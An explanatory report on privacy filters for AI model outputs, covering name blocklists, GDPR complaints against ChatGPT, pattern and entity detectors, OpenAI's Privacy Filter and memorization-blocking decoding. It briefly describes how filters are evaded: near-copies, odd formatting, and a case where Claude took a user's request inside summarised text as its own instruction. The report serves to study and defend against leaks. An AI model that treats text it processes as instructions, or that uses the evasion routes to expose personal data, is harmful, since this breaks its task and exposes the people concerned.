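Unlike a password, a name may belong to hundreds of people. If one of 200 people called David Faber persuades a company to block his name, the filter also affects the other 199. A teacher with a David Faber in her class couldn't get the assistant to write out the register. The AI Incident Database mentions the effect on users who share a listed name and the potential for abuse. For instance, anyone who can put a listed name into a document could stop an assistant from summarising it.

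Blocking a name also hides true information about the person on the list. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, complains that people who tried to research him got an error for more than a year. He is a legal commentator who has testified before Congress, so the filter hid plenty of legitimate information about him along with an accusation that ChatGPT had invented. A narrower rule is hard to write with exact matching. If the filter blocked Turley's name only when it appeared near the word "harassment", it would also block accurate accounts of how ChatGPT made up the story.

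Users could also use the error message to work out who was on OpenAI's unpublished list. Anyone could try a name and see whether the chat broke, and within a few days users had found six names. This is a side channel, meaning that a system's behaviour gives away information that its text does not. It matters little for a long random key, which has too many possible values to try, but an attacker can take names to test from any directory. The Independent reported concerns about the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it, and the six names did get international coverage.

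ChatGPT would have concealed more by replying that it had no information about the person. But users could still have spotted the people on the list by comparing its answers with a web search, unless it gave the same reply about some people who weren't on it.

### Whether hiding counts as correcting or erasing

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to correct inaccurate personal data about them (Article 16) or to erase their data (Article 17). The right to erasure has exceptions, for example where the public interest requires the data. Article 5(1)(d) also requires companies to keep personal data accurate. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints asking regulators to apply these rules to ChatGPT.

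The April 2024 complaint concerns a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT kept giving for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that figure. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was impossible. It could block certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. OpenAI also introduced a form for requesting removal of personal data. In *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*, The Decoder expected the form to limit the damage without solving the problem.

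Exact matching works better for passwords than for wrong birth dates. A password is one string, so the list needs one entry. For someone between 20 and 80, there are about 22,000 possible birth dates, only one of which is right, and the model may produce a different wrong one each time. The only string that all these errors share is the person's name. A better filter could replace any birth date attributed to Schrems, but it would have to identify which person and event each date belongs to.

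The second complaint, from March 2025, is about a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, and it answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children (noyb, *AI hallucinations*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Holmen feared what would happen if the story spread in his home town. The complaint, which noyb (2025) addressed to the Norwegian regulator, relies on the accuracy rule in Article 5(1)(d).

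By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web when users asked about people, and it no longer produced the murder story. But noyb argues that the false information may still be in the model, and that the GDPR covers data a company processes internally as well as data it shows to users. It wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and retrain the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. It is unclear what deletion would mean here. As perhaps with Fernando's phone number, there may be no false record to find, because the model may have assembled the story from ordinary patterns in crime reports.

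Neither complaint has led to a published decision. Both went to the Irish regulator because OpenAI has its main EU establishment in Ireland. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the birth date complaint reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025 and was still pending that December. noyb still listed Holmen's complaint as pending in late November 2026, twenty months after he filed it.

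The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the EU's national regulators, has at least considered output filters. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even though the model holds no readable record of them. It also recognises that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred them statistically. That helps Holmen, since it weakens the argument that details a model made up were never personal data.

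The Board considers a model anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could obtain personal data about the people whose data helped train it, whether by questioning the model or by extracting the data directly. A filter helps only against questioning, and the Board writes that measures aimed at outputs may do nothing about direct extraction. A filter alone therefore can't make a model anonymous if personal data can still be extracted from it directly.

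A company that uses personal data without consent often relies on its "legitimate interest" in doing so, which it must weigh against the rights of the people concerned. The Board lists output filters among the measures that can help tip this balance in the company's favour, but it warns companies not to confuse these voluntary measures with those the law already requires. It also reminds regulators that they can order a company to erase unlawfully used training data or, in a serious case, the model. The Irish regulator, which requested the opinion, did not ask whether a filter satisfies a request for correction or erasure, and the Board did not settle that question.

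The courts haven't settled it either. In December 2024 Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform users properly, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes this as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, in a ruling based almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land (2026). The court found that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI, which PPC Land stresses is different from finding OpenAI innocent.

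### The case for suppression

Suppression has a precedent in European law. Bogen and colleagues compare it to a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on requests to remove search results about a person. Google had to hide the results in the versions of its search engine for EU countries, but did not necessarily have to delete the information from its storage. It was enough to prevent EU users from reaching the links by searching for the person's name, or at least to "seriously discourage" them.

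The practical argument for filters is also strong. *SoK* points out that truly removing knowledge from a model often means changing all its parameters, which is hard to do at scale and can damage the model, and that even then it is hard to guarantee the information is gone. Bogen and colleagues note that thousands of people may ask for erasure, and that the only fully reliable way to remove their records is to train a new model without them. A provider could batch the requests, but people would wait much longer for the next training run than for a new filter entry.

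The ChatGPT name block compares badly with Google's duty, however. A search engine that complies with the ruling hides only particular links, so a search for Turley would still find his columns. The name block hid everything about everyone called Jonathan Turley. It also didn't apply when the same models were used through the API, and a person who wants a false story suppressed would presumably want it suppressed in every product built on the model.

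The main objection to filtering is that it leaves the data in place. Bogen and colleagues accept this objection where the law calls for removal from the training data. Hiding the output may not address a person's complaint that a company used their data without consent. But removal can fail to protect someone who is worried about the output, since the model may still infer the same thing. Holmen feared that his neighbours would read the story. A filter that reliably blocked it would help him more than deleting every document that mentions him, whatever a regulator decides about the parameters.

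Correction is harder, because a blocked reply doesn't tell anyone when Schrems was born. In its complaint, noyb objected that ChatGPT gave wrong dates instead of replying that it didn't know. A filter that replaced any birth date for him with that reply would partly address the complaint, but one that only blocks his name would not.

If regulators accept suppression, Bogen and colleagues expect them to ask whether the company made a reasonable or proportionate effort, and to judge that by how hard the information is to extract. The quality of the test would then matter a great deal. A scorer like the one Deep and colleagues used would rate a filter as perfect if it blocked "convicted of murdering his sons" but let through the same accusation in other words.

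Erasure requests create a further difficulty, because a provider asked to erase someone's phone number may have to keep it on a list so that the filter can recognise it. The provider can instead store a fingerprint, a code that software computes from the number and cannot directly reverse. Fingerprints work well for long random keys, but by themselves they offer little protection for phone numbers. There are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so anyone who obtained the list could compute the fingerprint of every one and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this as long as the provider keeps that key safe.

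## Detecting personal data in text

Detectors can catch personal data that isn't on a list, such as a stranger's phone number that turns up in a web search. They can recognise it from its form, the words around it, or both. They range in complexity from one-line patterns to language models that rewrite the whole reply.

### Patterns and checksums

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes the format of an item, such as the three digits, two digits and four digits joined by hyphens in a US social security number. Patterns can also depend on nearby words. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) treat a date as a birth date only if it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", so the years in an employment history stay readable.

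Some numbers have a built-in check that a filter can use as well. Payment cards use the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. If $d_1$ is the rightmost digit, a valid number satisfies

$$\sum_{i\ \text{odd}} d_i + \sum_{i\ \text{even}} g(2d_i) \equiv 0 \pmod{10}, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \le 9 \\ x - 9 & \text{if } x > 9 \end{cases}$$

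Payment companies publish the number 5555 5555 5555 4444 for testing, and it passes the Luhn check. The undoubled digits (six fives and two fours) add up to 38. Among the doubled digits, each five becomes 10, whose digits add up to 1, and each four becomes 8, which makes 22 in all. The total is 60, a multiple of ten, so the number passes.

A random 16-digit number passes the checksum one time in ten, so if the shop's parcel numbers have 16 digits, the checksum removes about nine in ten of the false alarms they would cause. It also leaves a small gap, because changing any single digit of a valid card number makes it fail. If a model gets one digit of a real card number wrong, a filter that requires a valid checksum will let the other fifteen through. Phone numbers have no checksum, so a filter can't use this method to reduce false alarms for them.

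Patterns typically miss names. Yashwant and colleagues generated 100 synthetic CVs, each with nine personal details, and ran a set of patterns plus a rule that removed the applicant's name, which the system already knew. This caught 800 of the 900 details in about 0.2 milliseconds per CV. The 100 misses were the names of the applicants' referees, because a name like "Greta Fontaine" has the same form as any other two capitalised words. The pattern rules that Ahrend and colleagues ran on reasoning traces covered only seven of the eleven types of detail, leaving out names, sex, job titles and employers. According to *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat* (Davis, 2026), most detection in companies' data-loss tools still relies on patterns or keywords.

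### Named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition uses a statistical model to find names. Annotators label the people, places and organisations in a large body of text, and the model learns from spelling, capital letters and neighbouring words to label them in new text. Presidio, the open-source toolkit inside the Polish project's Guard, combines pattern matching with a recogniser from the spaCy language library (*SurrogateShield*, 2026).

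On the synthetic CVs, Presidio caught all 900 details in a median of 38 milliseconds. Yashwant and colleagues got the same result in 13 milliseconds by combining patterns with only the part of spaCy that finds names. A typical language model call in their setting took about nine seconds, so speed is no reason to rely on patterns alone.

The perfect score is weak evidence of the recogniser's accuracy, because every CV had the same layout and the generator chose from ten first names, ten surnames and five referees. The recogniser also mistook "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person's name, so the team added a list of words to ignore, then tested on CVs that contained the same phrase. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) measured Presidio's recall on hospital discharge notes at 0.91 and its precision at 0.61, so about four in ten of the tokens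 Presidio marked were not personal data.

Recognisers typically miss people's names that look like something else, such as Paris or Chase. *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (2025) reports both missed and misclassified items, especially with Presidio and the Starpii detector, and points to the difficulty of telling people, organisations and places apart.

Ordinary recognisers can detect only the categories in their training data. GLiNER, a family of small models that includes Ahrend and colleagues' GLiNER2, removes this limitation. The developer types the category in plain words, such as "email address" or "loyalty card number", and the model searches the text for spans that fit.

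### How OpenAI Privacy Filter labels a sentence

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a token classifier, a model that gives every token in a text a label. It began as a small generative language model. De Bourcy and colleagues replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that chooses a label, let the model use the words after a token as well as those before it, and trained it on labelled text. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for any one token, so it can run on a laptop. It labels the whole text in one pass, while a generative model produces its output one token at a time.

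The filter has eight categories, such as private phone numbers and secrets. Within each category a token can begin a span, lie inside it, end it, or be a span by itself. Together with a background label for everything else, this makes $8 \times 4 + 1 = 33$ classes. Here is a short sentence labelled by hand, with each word or group of digits treated as one token (real software often splits them further):

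| Token | Label |
|---|---|
| Call | background |
| Ana | begin, private person |
| Ruiz | end, private person |
| on | background |
| 020 | begin, private phone |
| 7946 | inside, private phone |
| 0958 | end, private phone |
| today | background |

The model gives each token a score for each of the 33 classes. Choosing the highest-scoring class for each token separately can produce inconsistent labels. Suppose "020" scores 2.0 as the beginning of a phone number and 1.0 as background, "7946" scores 1.0 as the inside and 1.4 as background, and "0958" scores 2.0 as the end and 1.2 as background. The chosen labels would be begin, background, end, and the filter would print the middle of the phone number.

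A decoder therefore picks the best sequence that makes sense as a whole. Let $s_t(y_t)$ be the score of label $y_t$ for token $t$, and let $b$ be an adjustable bonus or penalty for moving from one label to the next. Leaving out small terms for the start and end of the text, the decoder finds

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y\ \text{consistent}} \left[\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t(y_t) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} b(y_{t-1}, y_t) \right]$$

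When every $b$ is zero, marking the whole phone number scores $2.0 + 1.0 + 2.0 = 5.0$, while treating it all as background scores $1.0 + 1.4 + 1.2 = 3.6$. If the other labels score too low to affect the result, the decoder marks all three tokens.

Even this eight-token sentence has $33^8$ possible label sequences, or about 1.4 trillion. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. At each token, it keeps only the best sequence ending in each possible label, because a worse sequence ending in the same label can never lead to a better result. This takes at most $33 \times 33 = 1{,}089$ comparisons per token.

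The developer can adjust six of these transition settings to trade precision for recall. Suppose the shop's replies contain four doubtful words. Subtracting the background score from the person score gives +2.0 for Hannah and −0.4 for Rose, who are both customers, −0.3 for Dawn (a washing-up liquid) and −1.5 for May (the month). With no bonus for starting a span, the filter marks only Hannah, so its precision is 100 per cent and its recall is 50 per cent. With a bonus of 0.5, it also marks Rose and Dawn, which raises recall to 100 per cent and lowers precision to 67 per cent. No setting marks Rose without also marking Dawn, because Dawn's score is slightly higher.

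### Where Privacy Filter does well and badly

De Bourcy and colleagues report their main results on PII-Masking-300k, a collection of synthetic texts in six languages, where the filter had a token-level recall of 0.980 and precision of 0.940. When they checked the filter's apparent mistakes, they found that many were errors in the dataset's labels.

The first figures came from a dataset already partly cleaned by rules that resolved conflicting labels and removed labels from placeholders such as "Unknown". For the corrected figures, the team collected the spans that the filter had marked but the dataset had not, and used GPT-5.4 to check whether each was personal data. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 spans in 8,000 texts as personal data, and the team stopped counting them as errors. Precision rose to 0.968, and F1 rose from 0.960 to 0.974. Human reviewers checked 100 of the decisions and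 agreed with them all.

The correction is probably mostly right, but it could only raise the filter's score. When the team tried the same review on items that the dataset labelled and the filter missed, GPT-5.4 agreed with human reviewers only 85 per cent of the time, so they left those labels unchanged. OpenAI calls the filter state of the art on the corrected benchmark. A fair comparison would require the same review of every rival's disputed spans.

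The announcement's sample email also contains an apparent false positive. The filter masks a product launch date as a private date, although de Bourcy and colleagues define that category as dates that identify a private person.

The filter performed much worse on text less like its training data. On SPY, a synthetic collection of legal questions and medical consultations, its recall was 0.795 and its precision 0.414 without extra training. Training on 1 per cent of the collection raised recall to 0.871 and precision to 0.888, and training on 10 per cent raised both to about 0.96.

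Part of the improvement comes from learning SPY's odd definition of personal data, so the result is a weaker argument for training the filter on one's own data than it seems. SPY labels only the details of the person asking the question. If someone writes about a neighbour and the filter marks the neighbour's name, that counts as a false alarm. Training on SPY therefore teaches the filter to leave other people's details alone, which would be a mistake in the shop example, where the stray phone number belonged to another customer.

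De Bourcy and colleagues also used simple English sentences to test how much the filter depends on clues, such as the words "My home landline number is" before a number. The table gives recall for several categories.

| Category | Clue before the item | Clue after it | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Names | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Phone numbers | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
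| Secrets | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Addresses | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| All eight categories | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

An email address is recognisable anywhere. A bare string of digits could be anything, and the filter missed two in three phone numbers that had no clue. This matters for streamed replies, where a small buffer can separate a number from the words that explain it. The figures for addresses are poor even with a clue. (Elsewhere de Bourcy and colleagues give recall of 0.956, not 0.863, for what appears to be the same set of 1,181 English examples with the clue first, and they don't explain the difference.)

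The clue also has to be close to the data it identifies. In another test, a speaker says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later, after unrelated chat. Recall fell as the gap grew. De Bourcy and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few examples of this kind, but the model's design also limits how large the gap can be. Each of its eight layers lets a token draw on 128 tokens on either side, so if all the layers work this way, information can travel at most 1,024 tokens. A clue further back than that can't affect the label, even with better training, although the filter accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

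Unusual formatting also lowered recall, to 0.631 for odd spacing, 0.674 for digits written as words, and 0.812 for items broken across lines. When a sentence described a personal detail as something else, as the chatbots did with Fernando's number, recall was 0.687.

Recall also varies by language. When a clue preceded the personal data, recall ranged from 0.715 to 0.821 across eleven languages outside the main benchmark and was lowest in Turkish, Indonesian and Arabic. On longer synthetic texts, it ranged from 0.801 in Hausa to 0.931 in Portuguese.

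### What 98 per cent recall means in use

De Bourcy and colleagues warn against treating the filter as a guarantee, and they count relying on its default settings without testing them on one's own text as a misuse. Even if recall were 98 per cent on every kind of text, the filter would still miss 2 per cent of the personal data it was meant to detect.

Suppose a letter contains 20 personal details, the filter has a 98 per cent chance of catching each one, and a miss on one detail has no bearing on the others. The chance that it catches them all is

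$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

One letter in three would still contain at least one personal detail. The filter would need to catch about 99.95 per cent of these details to leave 99 letters in 100 with none.

The estimate assumes that the filter catches or misses each detail independently. If the 20 details are one surname repeated 20 times, the filter will probably catch either all of them or none, and the share of clean letters will be closer to 98 per cent. The letters that fail will expose the name throughout. The published 0.98 is also measured per token, not per whole item. A "clean" letter has no detail from the eight categories, but it may still identify someone, for example as the only dentist in a village.

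The other calculation concerns alarms. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a leak, and the filter catches 98 per cent of leaks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless replies. Out of 100,000 replies, 100 leak and the filter catches 98 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.001}{0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} = \frac{98}{98 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

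Improving the detector's recall hardly changes this. Even if a filter caught every leak, only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise that figure to about 50 per cent. When leaks are rare, reducing false alarms therefore does more than improving recall to make alarms trustworthy. While false alarms remain common, redaction suits the filter better than blocking, because a false alarm removes only a word or two instead of the whole answer.

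The 1 per cent figure is also optimistic, because many of the shop's replies properly include personal data, such as the customer's own address, and a detector that only recognises addresses will flag those too. Deciding whether a particular reader should see an address requires a different kind of filter.

### General language models as redactors

A developer can also ask a general language model to mask the personal details in the text. This needs no special detector, and the model may use context that a small classifier misses.

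Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025), in *PRvL*, compared several ways of masking personal data with language models against a conventional tagger built on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. They trained some models on pairs of original and masked texts, trained others to follow a written instruction with examples, and gave a third group similar examples at the time of use. The test set was 1,000 synthetic texts. The best language model, DeepSeek-Q1 trained with instructions, had almost the same recall as the BERT tagger (0.981 against 0.982) but higher precision (0.973 against 0.907).

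Without such training or examples, the open models often failed to return a masked sentence. Every system Garza and colleagues tried did worse on an outside collection of English texts. GPT-4 with examples had the highest recall there, at 0.776, and the BERT tagger, at 0.737, beat both trained language models. Garza and colleagues conclude that language-model redactors generalise well, and their Spanish and Italian tests support this: the tagger's precision fell to 0.408 and 0.301, while the language models' stayed above 0.85. But even GPT-4 missed almost a quarter of the details in the unfamiliar English texts, which is not good generalisation.

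Generative redactors make some familiar mistakes, such as leaving "Jordan" unmasked in a sentence about an email. They can also add words, because they write the text out again. One model turned "Thank you for your interest" into a sentence thanking a masked person, though the original mentioned no one. A classifier can mark the wrong words, but it can't add any because it only labels the existing text. A developer who uses a generative redactor should check that the output matches the original everywhere except the masks.

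Language models also mistake text they are supposed to redact for instructions. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested this on Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its Claude models. Clio prompts Claude to summarise conversations without including names. Unusual names still appeared in 3.9 per cent of the summaries, and in 18.2 per cent when the user's message included an ordinary editing request about the same word. The user intended no attack, but Claude took a request meant for the assistant as one meant for the summariser.

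Large models are also slow. In Zambare and colleagues' tests on hospital notes, Llama-70B processed 10 words a second, while ClinicalBERT, a small classifier, processed 2,446. After training on 1,000 similar notes, ClinicalBERT also scored higher, with recall and precision both at 0.99, compared with 0.97 and 0.75 for Llama-70B. The notes came from a single hospital collection, so the classifier benefited from familiar text, but a developer with a steady supply of similar documents would have the same advantage.

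### Independent comparisons

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) reports F1 scores for Privacy Filter on 32 benchmarks and compares it with Presidio, GLiNER and GPT-4o on several of them. None of the systems had extra training on the test data.

| Test texts | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (AI4Privacy) | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
| General (Nemotron) | 0.559 | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.478 |
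| Customer support | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Financial documents | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
| Medical questions | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
| Legal questions | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.587 |

Most of these scores are far below OpenAI's 0.96, partly because Uppala gave credit only when a detector marked exactly the right characters. Marking "Ms Ruiz" where the dataset has "Ruiz" counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though the name is hidden. On customer-support texts, Privacy Filter's recall was 0.841 even by this standard, but its precision of 0.462 lowered its score.

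The ranking of the detectors is more informative than their scores. Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all six collections. It did best on AI4Privacy, a sample from the family of datasets that OpenAI used for its headline result, and its lead over GLiNER was very small on Nemotron. On medical and legal questions, GLiNER did slightly better than Privacy Filter and GPT-4o did much better. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, so a current one would probably do better. A little local training data may matter more than the choice of detector. XLM-RoBERTa, another small classifier, overtook Privacy Filter on AI4Privacy after training on about 500 labelled examples.

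There is little evidence on cloud services. *SurrogateShield* objects to Amazon's and Google's detectors because the developer must send them the text, which exposes the data that needs protecting. That objection is weaker for a developer whose model already runs in the same company's cloud. Zambare and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison in which Amazon's detector for medical text had recall of 0.80 and a specialised clinical tool had 0.99. The comparison is six years old, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the current service is.

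Nearly all of these tests use human-written documents or synthetic texts with planted details. Very few use an assistant's replies, which are what an output filter inspects. Ahrend and colleagues' study is the main exception, and even the best of its five filters fell well short of the headline recall. GLiNER2 was the most consistent, with a risk-weighted score of at least 0.619 on every model. *CTIGuardian* (2025) also runs Presidio on the output of a language model further trained on security reports, as a baseline for its own redactor.

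It is hard to predict how well detectors' results on documents carry over to assistants' replies. Assistants write tidy sentences and often put a clue before the item ("her phone number is"), which should help a detector. But they also write tables, bare lists and one-line answers, which lack such clues.

### Whose details get missed

Average recall also hides differences between people. *In the Name of Fairness* (2023) found that software for removing names from clinical records was systematically biased, leaving some demographic groups more exposed than others. Zambare and colleagues tested newer systems on English hospital notes, after replacing the American names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers with ones from five other language communities. They had trained the two BERT models on notes with American identifiers, and gave Llama-70B only a prompt with an example. The table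 gives recall.

| Detector | American | Mandarin | Spanish | Hindi | French | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Llama-70B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

BERT missed 1 per cent of American identifiers and 25 per cent of Bengali ones in otherwise similar notes. Presidio's recall, counting only the types of detail it masks, ranged from 0.85 for Bengali to 0.94 for Mandarin. Recall for men's and women's names usually differed by less than 0.05.

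The problem is fairly easy to fix. When Zambare and colleagues trained the BERT models on notes with identifiers from all the communities, recall rose above 0.99 for each. Recall was at least 0.95 even when they left the community being tested out of the training data. Training on several naming traditions seems to reduce a model's reliance on American ones.

Pham and colleagues studied a different source of unfairness, names that resemble other words. They collected about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, such as the Brazilian name Albanir. They put each name into short passages that could describe either a person or a thing. GPT-5 recognised 72 per cent of these names as people, compared with 97 per cent of popular American first names. It recognised 12 per cent of the names that resemble minerals. PrivateAI, a commercial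 detector, also found 72 per cent of the unusual names, and Flair, a conventional recogniser, found 83 per cent.

These passages were deliberately difficult. Human readers in a survey recognised only about two-thirds of a selection that the models often got wrong. The figures therefore show which people are more exposed, but not how often leaks would happen in practice. Newer models have narrowed the gap, with Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash finding 92 to 93 per cent of the same names. An organisation that runs a small detector to save time and money doesn't get that improvement.

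A filter can have high average recall and still protect a minority poorly. Suppose it catches the names of 5 per cent of the shop's customers 80 per cent of the time, and everyone else's 99 per cent of the time. Its overall recall is $0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 0.98$, the same as the headline result, but it misses the minority's names twenty times as often as other customers' names.

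## Blocking copies of training data

Another kind of filter compares the reply with the model's training data and blocks whatever matches. A detector has to recognise a name before it can hide it, so it protects some people worse than others, but this filter can find an unusual name as easily as a common one. It also needs no separate list of secrets, because it checks replies against the training data directly. However, those data run to hundreds of gigabytes or more, most of them harmless, and a model can disclose what a passage contains without copying it exactly.

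### Why models repeat their training text

During training, software adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token comes next in each training text. Usually the model improves by picking up general patterns. If the same passage turns up hundreds of times, though, learning that exact passage also reduces the error, and the model may later reproduce it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, count a passage $x$ from the training data as memorized if someone who doesn't have the data can still find a prompt $p$ after which the model writes it word for word:

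$$\mathrm{Gen}(p) = x$$

Researchers measured how often nine open models with public training data copied that data word for word. Each model wrote a billion tokens after short random prompts, and the researchers counted every run of at least 50 tokens that matched the training data exactly. Apart from quotations, new news articles shared no run longer than 25 tokens with older web text, so 50 was a cautious threshold. Such copies made up between 0.16 and 1.44 per cent of the models' output.

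Larger models copied more of their training data. RedPajama with seven billion parameters copied at almost twice the rate of the three-billion version. Models trained on the same data several times also copied more of it. Many providers remove duplicate passages before training, but the larger Pythia model copied at about the same rate whether it trained on deduplicated data (0.60 per cent) or not (0.55 per cent). Nasr and colleagues attribute this to coarse deduplication. A provider that has deduplicated its data may therefore still want an output filter.

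### Rejecting a reply or steering around a copy

*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) compares two such filters. One, retroactive censoring, searches the training data for the model's finished reply. If it finds a match, it discards the reply and runs the model again with different random choices. When the model assigns very high probability to a memorized passage, every run may produce the same text, and the user gets no reply. A filter that checks only whole replies also misses a reply that begins with a copied paragraph and continues with new text.

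MemFree decoding works while the model is writing. Beforehand, the provider stores sequences of $n$ tokens from the training data in a set $S$. Each time the model is about to add a token $t$ to the text so far, $w_1, \dots, w_i$, the software checks whether $t$ would complete a stored sequence. If it would, the software sets that token's probability to zero:

$$P'(t) = 0 \quad \text{if} \quad (w_{i-n+2}, \dots, w_i,\, t) \in S$$

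The model then chooses among the remaining tokens, so it doesn't need to start again. The check includes the end of the prompt, so a user can't bypass it by typing the first half of a stored sequence.

For example, the invented training sentence "Write to Ana Ruiz at 9 Mill Lane Toledo" has nine tokens, if each word and number counts as one. With $n = 5$, it contains five sequences of five tokens. The model has written "Write to Ana Ruiz" and has memorized the rest.

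| Model's first choice | Sequence it would complete | Stored? | Token added |
|---|---|---|---|
| at | Write to Ana Ruiz at | Yes | a comma, the next most likely token |
| 9 | to Ana Ruiz [comma] 9 | No | 9 |
| Mill | Ana Ruiz [comma] 9 Mill | No | Mill |
| Lane | Ruiz [comma] 9 Mill Lane | No | Lane |
| Toledo | [comma] 9 Mill Lane Toledo | No | Toledo |

The result is "Write to Ana Ruiz, 9 Mill Lane Toledo". None of the five stored sequences appears in the reply, so MemFree's guarantee holds, but the reader has the whole address. All five sequences included the word "at", so replacing it avoided them all. The filter has no information about which token in a sequence is private.

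MemFree suits streamed replies because it checks each token before the reader sees it. However, it has to change the model's probabilities, so it is mainly useful to whoever runs the model. A company that uses a model through an API usually can't install it.

### Storing billions of sequences

Looking up every token in hundreds of gigabytes of text would be slow, so Ippolito and colleagues use a Bloom filter, a compact structure that records which sequences are in a set without storing the sequences themselves. It consists of a long row of $m$ bits, all starting at 0, and $k$ hash functions, formulas that each turn a sequence into a position in the row. To add a sequence, the software sets the bits at its $k$ positions to 1. To look up a sequence, it checks the bits at that sequence's positions. If any of them is 0, the sequence is definitely not in the set, and if all are 1, it probably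 is.

Suppose a tiny Bloom filter has ten bits and two hash functions. Storing one sequence sets bits 3 and 7, and storing another sets bits 1 and 8. A new sequence that hashes to bits 3 and 8 will look as if it had been stored, which is a false positive. False negatives can't happen, because the software never sets a bit back to 0.

The false-positive rate depends on how full the row is. After the provider has stored $N$ sequences, the chance that a particular bit is still 0 is about $e^{-kN/m}$. A false positive requires all $k$ bits to be 1, so its probability is roughly

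$$f \approx \left(1 - e^{-kN/m}\right)^k$$

With ten bits per sequence and seven hash functions, this gives about 0.8 per cent. Choosing the best $k$ and solving for the size gives the formula that Ippolito and colleagues use:

$$m = \frac{-N \ln f}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

A filter with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent therefore needs about 9.6 bits per sequence, however long the sequences are. The team used ten-token sequences from the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Storing all of them would have taken 40.5 gigabytes, but storing only the repeated ones took 1.6 gigabytes, enough for about 1.3 billion sequences by the formula. One processor core could look up 10,000 sequences in 50 milliseconds.

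### What MemFree caught and what it missed

The team tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile, with a filter containing sequences that occur at least ten times in the Pile. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of 30,000 passages from the Pile and compared the next 50 with the original. The largest model, with six billion parameters, continued more than 12,000 passages word for word without a filter and four with MemFree. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile, so they weren't in the filter.

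To look for near-copies, the team used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short runs of words two texts share. They counted a continuation as approximate memorization if it scored above 0.75 against the original. By this measure, the unfiltered models had memorized up to twice as much as exact matching detected. So in the worst case, about half of the memorized continuations would have passed a filter for exact copies without anyone trying to evade it.

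MemFree made the continuations less similar to the originals. Their BLEU score, a measure of similarity, stayed at around 0.6 instead of rising with model size as it did without MemFree. But some near-copies passed, because avoiding a ten-token match may require changing only one token in every ten. Most continuations needed fewer than five changes, such as a different punctuation mark, a spelling mistake or "&" in place of "and". In 0.16 per cent of cases, MemFree raised the similarity score by more than 0.1.

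Many of the near-copies were lists of numbers. If MemFree changes a digit in a phone number, the reader gets a wrong number, but changing only a space or a bracket still reveals the right one. BLEU can't distinguish these cases because it measures shared wording and gives a digit no more weight than any other token. Ippolito and colleagues warn that their threshold may count too much or too little.

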